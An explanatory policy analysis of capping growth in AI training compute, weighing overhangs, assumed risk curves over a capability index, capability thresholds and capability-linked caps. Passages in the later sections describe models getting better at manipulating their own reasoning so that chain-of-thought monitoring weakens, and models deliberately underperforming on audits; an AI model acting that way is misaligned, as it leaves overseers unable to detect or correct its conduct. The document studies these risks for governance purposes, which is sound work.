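The gain in the first row is as large as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and is probably an upper limit. OpenAI would not have bought as many chips if it couldn't train larger models on them, and a run 700 times as large would need about 26 times as much text at a fixed ratio of text to model size. Engineers would also have to make such a run work without practising on intermediate sizes. They might need to scale up in several steps, but with the chips already installed, those steps could follow each other within months.

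Something similar may have happened without a cap. At the end of 2025 OpenAI could have trained a model with about 30 times GPT-5's compute. Epoch AI had warned in September that fast scaling could return, because data-centre construction had continued while training runs grew slowly. gw attributes the faster fall in OpenAI's loss from February 2026 partly to the use of such spare compute. If gw is right, OpenAI caught up after two slow years of pretraining, so the delay did not last.

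The delays of 1.7 and 6.3 years apply only to milestones that developers reach while the cap is in force. Once it ends, they can recover most of the lost training compute in a few large runs, so the remaining delay would come mainly from the research they didn't do. In the steady case, where research never slowed, very little of the delay would last.

Commenters on Nardo's proposal raised this problem in 2023. One warned that holding AI compute to the growth rate of computing in general would leave a constant overhang, making it relatively easy for someone to rush ahead. Another replied that the target grows slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. That answers the objection only if spending stays flat, but spending has grown much faster than chips have improved. A third commenter thought that stopping defectors from exploiting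 an overhang might still be easier than making very capable AI safe on a short timescale.

As a compromise, the first commenter suggested slowing the growth of training runs but letting them gradually catch up with the available hardware. After five years of the 0.2 OOM target, the largest run would have to grow about fourfold a year, while chips grew 2.5-fold, to close the tenfold gap in another five years. That fourfold rate is close to the one the cap originally replaced.

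## Why equal compute multiples may not add equal risk

A cap with a constant multiplier treats every doubling of training compute alike. That is roughly right for the capability index, where each doubling adds about the same number of points from any starting level. It may be badly wrong for risk, which here means the expected annual harm from having models of a given capability in use.

### The same doubling on three risk curves

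Nobody has measured how risk depends on capability, so the three curves below are assumptions, with numbers chosen for convenience. Each sets risk at 1 unit for an ECI score of 150, GPT-5's level. With the 2026 inputs, a year under a cap of 2 adds just under 10 ECI points in the steady case. About a third of that gain comes from doubling compute and the rest from better methods. The table rounds the gain to 10 points and compares a year that starts at 150 with one that starts at 170, a little above GPT-6 Astra's 166.

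| Assumed risk curve | Risk added in a year from 150 | Risk added in a year from 170 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional: each point adds 0.1 units | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential: risk doubles with every 10 points | 1 | 4 |
| Threshold: risk jumps from 1 to 10 at a score of 175 | 0 | 9 |

Experience at the lower level would give little warning of a sharper rise in risk later, because the proportional and exponential curves both rise by 1 unit between 150 and 160, and the threshold curve stays flat until it jumps.

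Whether risk looks proportional or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure capability. The index has no natural zero, so "proportional" here only means that equal gains add equal risk. The index is close to a logarithm of METR's time horizon, so someone who thinks risk is proportional to the length of task a model can complete should expect risk to rise steeply and exponentially with the index. If the horizon doubles every 5 points, the year that starts at 150 adds 3 units of risk and the year that starts at 170 adds 48.

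Without a cap, capability would rise by 14 points in the year. Starting from 170, the cap lowers year-end risk by 0.4 units on the proportional curve and by about 2.6 on the exponential one. On the threshold curve, it delays the jump by less than two months but doesn't change year-end risk, because both paths pass 175 within the year. If the threshold were at 182 instead, the capped path would end the year just below it, and the cap would appear to have prevented all 9 units.

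Slower growth also means more time at each level. Going from 150 to 180 takes 26 months at 14 points a year and 36 months at 10. If the yearly risk at each level stayed the same, people would face less risk by any given date under the cap but 40 percent more in total on the way to 180. For the cap to reduce that total, they would have to use the extra time to cut the yearly risk at each level by at least 29 percent.

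### Abilities that appear once a task can be finished

A threshold is plausible when harm requires completing a whole task. To break into a computer system, an attacker has to find a flaw, write code that exploits it, and then use the access. If a model can do all but one of these steps, the attacker still needs an expert. Once it can do the last step too, people without expertise can attempt the attack, and they can run many copies of the model at once.

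All-or-nothing benchmark scores can matter for the same reason. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of self-driving cars, which people judge by how often they crash. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may appear only after fine-tuning or better prompting, so a developer could release a model without knowing what it can do.

Software exploitation provides a recent example. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

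A cap of 2 leaves 69 percent of capability growth in the steady case, so developers take about 22 months to fall seven months behind the trend. If exploitation ability normally rises in step with the general index, one jump of this size cancels nearly two years of the cap's effect on that ability. But exploitation ability was already rising before the jump, and at the old pace models would have reached the same level by about November 2026. The example therefore supports a steep and uneven risk curve better than a single step from safe to dangerous.

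Models can also become dangerous with far less compute than the largest models use. When researchers repurposed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for general models but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, or a decade of growth under a cap of 2. A cap that applies only to the largest training run would not limit compute growth in these smaller models.

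Forecasters don't know where the next thresholds are. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), Pachocki can't name the transformative abilities he expects at OpenAI's next loss levels, and he adds that perhaps nobody tests for them today. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that earlier falls in loss brought fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity and most recently results on open mathematical problems. KIberblick reports that solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

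The loss figures also give a reason to expect less risk from later doublings of compute. If the floor is 0.6 and methods don't change, then with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.155, lowering the loss from 0.99 to 0.92 takes 3.6 times the compute, while lowering it from 0.76 to 0.69 takes about 41 times. Each doubling therefore lowers the loss by less than the one before. Risk per doubling rises only if the risk from new abilities, per unit of loss reduction, grows faster than the reductions shrink.

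### Feedback and weaker oversight

Capability that speeds up AI research adds risk indirectly, because it makes every later ability arrive sooner. METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that this effect has begun. Kaplan argues that, given the uncertainties about alignment, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A doubling of compute that lets AI run much of the research itself could therefore increase risk far more than an earlier doubling that added the same number of index points.

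Oversight may also weaken as models improve. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, its main way of checking how models behave in new situations. Models increasingly mix their private reasoning with tool use and messages to people, both of which developers have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them smarter even without written reasoning. If added compute both raises capability and makes misconduct harder to detect, risk grows faster than capability.

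Pachocki also notes that AI can become very useful or very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, without surpassing all of them. A general index averages over many abilities, so it could keep rising smoothly while a model gains the last ability in a dangerous combination.

### Where a slowdown buys its time

If later capability gains carry more risk, the timing of a delay matters as much as its length. Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project object that holding capabilities research to a constant share of compute adds most of the extra time at low capability, where the risks are lower and AI systems can help less with safety research.

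A growth cap with a constant multiplier has the same weakness. The table compares twofold growth under a cap with fivefold growth, and shows how long the cap delays a gain of 10 ECI points at today's rate of algorithmic progress and at a much faster rate that AI researchers might achieve.

| Yearly gain from algorithms without a cap | Time for 10 points without a cap | Delay, steady case | Delay, proportional case |
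|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 points | 8.6 months | 3.9 months | 11.3 months |
| 30 points | 3.2 months | 0.4 months | 4.2 months |

In the steady case, the same rule causes a delay of four months at the slower rate and less than two weeks at the faster one. A cap on all research compute loses less of its effect, but only if AI researchers still depend on compute for experiments as much as human researchers do now.

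A slowdown's benefits also depend on what people do with each month. Suppose a month at the faster stage is worth five times as much as a month now. In the proportional case, the late delay of 4.2 months would be worth 21 of today's months, almost twice as much as the early delay of 11.3 months. In the steady case, the late delay would be worth only about two of today's months, half as much as the early delay in that case. So even if late months are worth more, a constant cap is useful late only if it also slows research.

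Lifland and colleagues also see reasons to do some of the slowing early. If a company can't protect its models, keeping them weaker for longer limits what rivals can steal or distil while security improves. A government that plans to wait for fully automated software engineering may change its mind or notice too late that companies have reached it. Early rules set a precedent and give officials practice. The team disagrees about whether aggressive pacing would already be clearly good, but all favour piloting a moderate version now.

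### The case for a constant multiplier

Defences and institutions improve with calendar time, as companies install security fixes and governments pass laws and hire people to enforce them. None of this depends directly on how many times compute has doubled. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes two schools of thought. One treats AI as "normal technology" that would advance as the printing press and the internet did, giving society a chance to adapt. On that view, a rule that spreads capability gains evenly over the years could be close to ideal. The other school expects superintelligence, for which earlier technologies are a weaker guide.

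Risk may also depend on the gap between the newest models and the ones defenders use. If defenders are always a year behind, attackers with the newest model have a 14-point advantage on the recent trend and just under 10 points under a cap of 2. The advantage is the same at a score of 150 as at 170. If it determines the risk, equal compute multiples do add equal risk, because the risk depends on the speed of progress rather than the level reached.

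That argument fails for dangers that defenders can't keep up with, such as an engineered pathogen that spreads faster than anyone can produce a vaccine. The argument also depends on defenders having access to good models. Pachocki thinks the need for defensive systems is the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, and that there is only a narrow window to secure critical systems with the best models available. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. A cap could slow attackers, but it could also delay the tools defenders need.

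A cap that covers only one country may also erode that country's lead. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the US leads China by about four to eight months. If Chinese developers stayed on the old trend while a cap of 2 slowed American ones, the lead would disappear in roughly 13 to 25 months in the steady case. In practice it would probably last longer, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the US. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would need about a year to catch up even if US companies stopped completely.

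A constant multiplier also has administrative advantages. A company can work out next year's limit from one number, and an inspector can check compliance without judging how dangerous a model is. A numerical rule that applies to everyone also gives a government little room to punish a particular company. Lifland and colleagues consider this an important advantage over regulation based on expert judgements of risk. These strengths could outweigh a poor match to the true risk curve if a more precise rule would be easy to evade or abuse.

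### Compute as a proxy for risk

Research on compute thresholds has examined this trade-off, although most of it concerns thresholds that trigger duties, not limits on growth. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. They still consider it the best available first filter. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without learning trade secrets. Using less compute generally makes a model less capable, so developers usually have little to gain by cutting it to evade the rule.

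Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold to decide which models regulators examine, and capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need. The EU's AI Act similarly presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk, and requires their developers to test them, secure them and report serious incidents. If a harmless model crosses such a threshold, its developer loses some time on tests, whereas a growth cap would stop the training run. Compute therefore has to be a more accurate proxy for risk when it is used for a cap than when it is used to select models for testing, or the government must be willing to grant exceptions. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that regulators can remove them if they prove unnecessary.

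A compute threshold can be set too low or too high. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that only two models had used more than 10²³ operations in 2017, and that more than 200 had done so by the time of the article. A threshold at 10²³ would mostly catch models that have caused no extreme harm, while a much higher one would miss smaller models with dangerous specialities.

The right threshold could rise or fall over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Researchers may learn that models of a given size pose little danger, society may get better at coping with attacks and failures, and falling costs may bring many small developers under rules meant for a few large ones. With a growth cap, regulators would raise or lower the multiplier instead.

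The proxy also weakens when developers find ways to add capability with less training compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning typically used about 1 percent as much. Yet they cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could raise capability as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws then in preparation assumed that capability comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. The warning about reasoning has held up, but the suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits has not, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell rapidly in 2026. A cap that counts both stages of training covers some of these other sources of capability, but it still leaves out the compute used to run the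 finished model.

### Multipliers that tighten

If risk rises exponentially, a regulator could tighten the multiplier each year. Suppose the first year adds 10 index points and no later year may add more risk than the first. If risk doubles every 10 points, the permitted gains over the first four years are 10, 5.8, 4.2 and 3.2 points. The table converts these gains into multipliers using the 2026 inputs.

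| Year | Permitted gain in ECI points | Multiplier, steady case | Multiplier, proportional case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

In the steady case, the largest training run must shrink from the second year on, because better methods alone add more than the permitted gain. Few governments would keep such a schedule for long. In the proportional case, the multiplier falls but stays above 1, so gradual tightening looks far more practical for a cap on all research compute.

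A schedule announced in advance is as easy to check as a constant cap. But it encourages developers to finish large runs before the limit tightens, and it can't account for an unexpected jump like the one in exploitation ability. It also creates a compute overhang. After four years of the steady-case schedule, the largest run would be about a third smaller than at the start, while a supply of chips that grew 2.5-fold a year would be 39 times as large.

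Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises this concern about the AI Futures Project's plan for a US-China deal, which would pause software progress just before an intelligence explosion while both sides build up large amounts of compute. The compute could help make AI safer, but it would greatly speed up the explosion if the deal collapsed. Developers would then carry out many postponed doublings at once, at a capability level where each may be most dangerous. According to Lifland and colleagues, the AI Futures Project's answer is a mechanism for "mutually assured compute destruction".

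### Caps tied to measured capability

A regulator could instead set the multiplier based on measured capability. Lifland and colleagues suggest adjusting compute limits with an index like the ECI, preferably one that includes private tests and gives more weight to dangerous abilities such as automating AI research. Auditors would need to see results for models that companies use only internally. They would also need to check whether models deliberately underperform. For example, they could briefly train a model on the tested tasks to see whether a hidden ability appears.

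Suppose the target is 10 points a year and a tenfold increase in compute is worth 11 points. If the frontier rises by 14 points, the regulator lowers the next year's multiplier by 4/11 of an order of magnitude, from 2 to about 0.87. This rule adjusts for better algorithms, which a fixed multiplier does not, but every measurement error also changes how much compute developers may use. Epoch AI gives o1's score a 90 percent interval 2.8 points wide and Gemini 2.5 Pro's an interval 4.7 points wide. Moving from one end of the interval to the other changes the permitted multiplier by a factor of 1.8 for o1 and 2.7 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

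Capability-linked caps would also depend on measurement, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. A developer can calculate a run's compute beforehand but can test the finished model only afterwards. A capability-linked cap therefore can't stop the first model that crosses an unexpected threshold, though it can restrict the next one.

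Some indicators track the sources of unequal risk more directly than a general score does. Anthropic proposes measuring, among other things, the share of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. A rule could tighten the multiplier when AI's share of research rises, and loosen it only after oversight improves. Pachocki's common limits on pretraining loss have a similar condition, although Stanciuc notes that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

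Lifland and colleagues would ultimately prefer to limit risk itself. In their example, independent assessors with the same access as employees estimate the risk from each company's operations, and the government allows each company an average of roughly 1 percent a month. With three companies, that adds up to a 40 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover in about 17 months, compared with an assumed 75 percent at full speed. They acknowledge that this is enormous by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

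Unlike a compute cap, such a rule would reward a company for withdrawing a misaligned model or using a safer but less efficient design. But it depends on assessors who can quantify an unprecedented danger and resist pressure from companies and governments. Until assessors can do both, a compute cap could serve as a limit that they may tighten but not relax.
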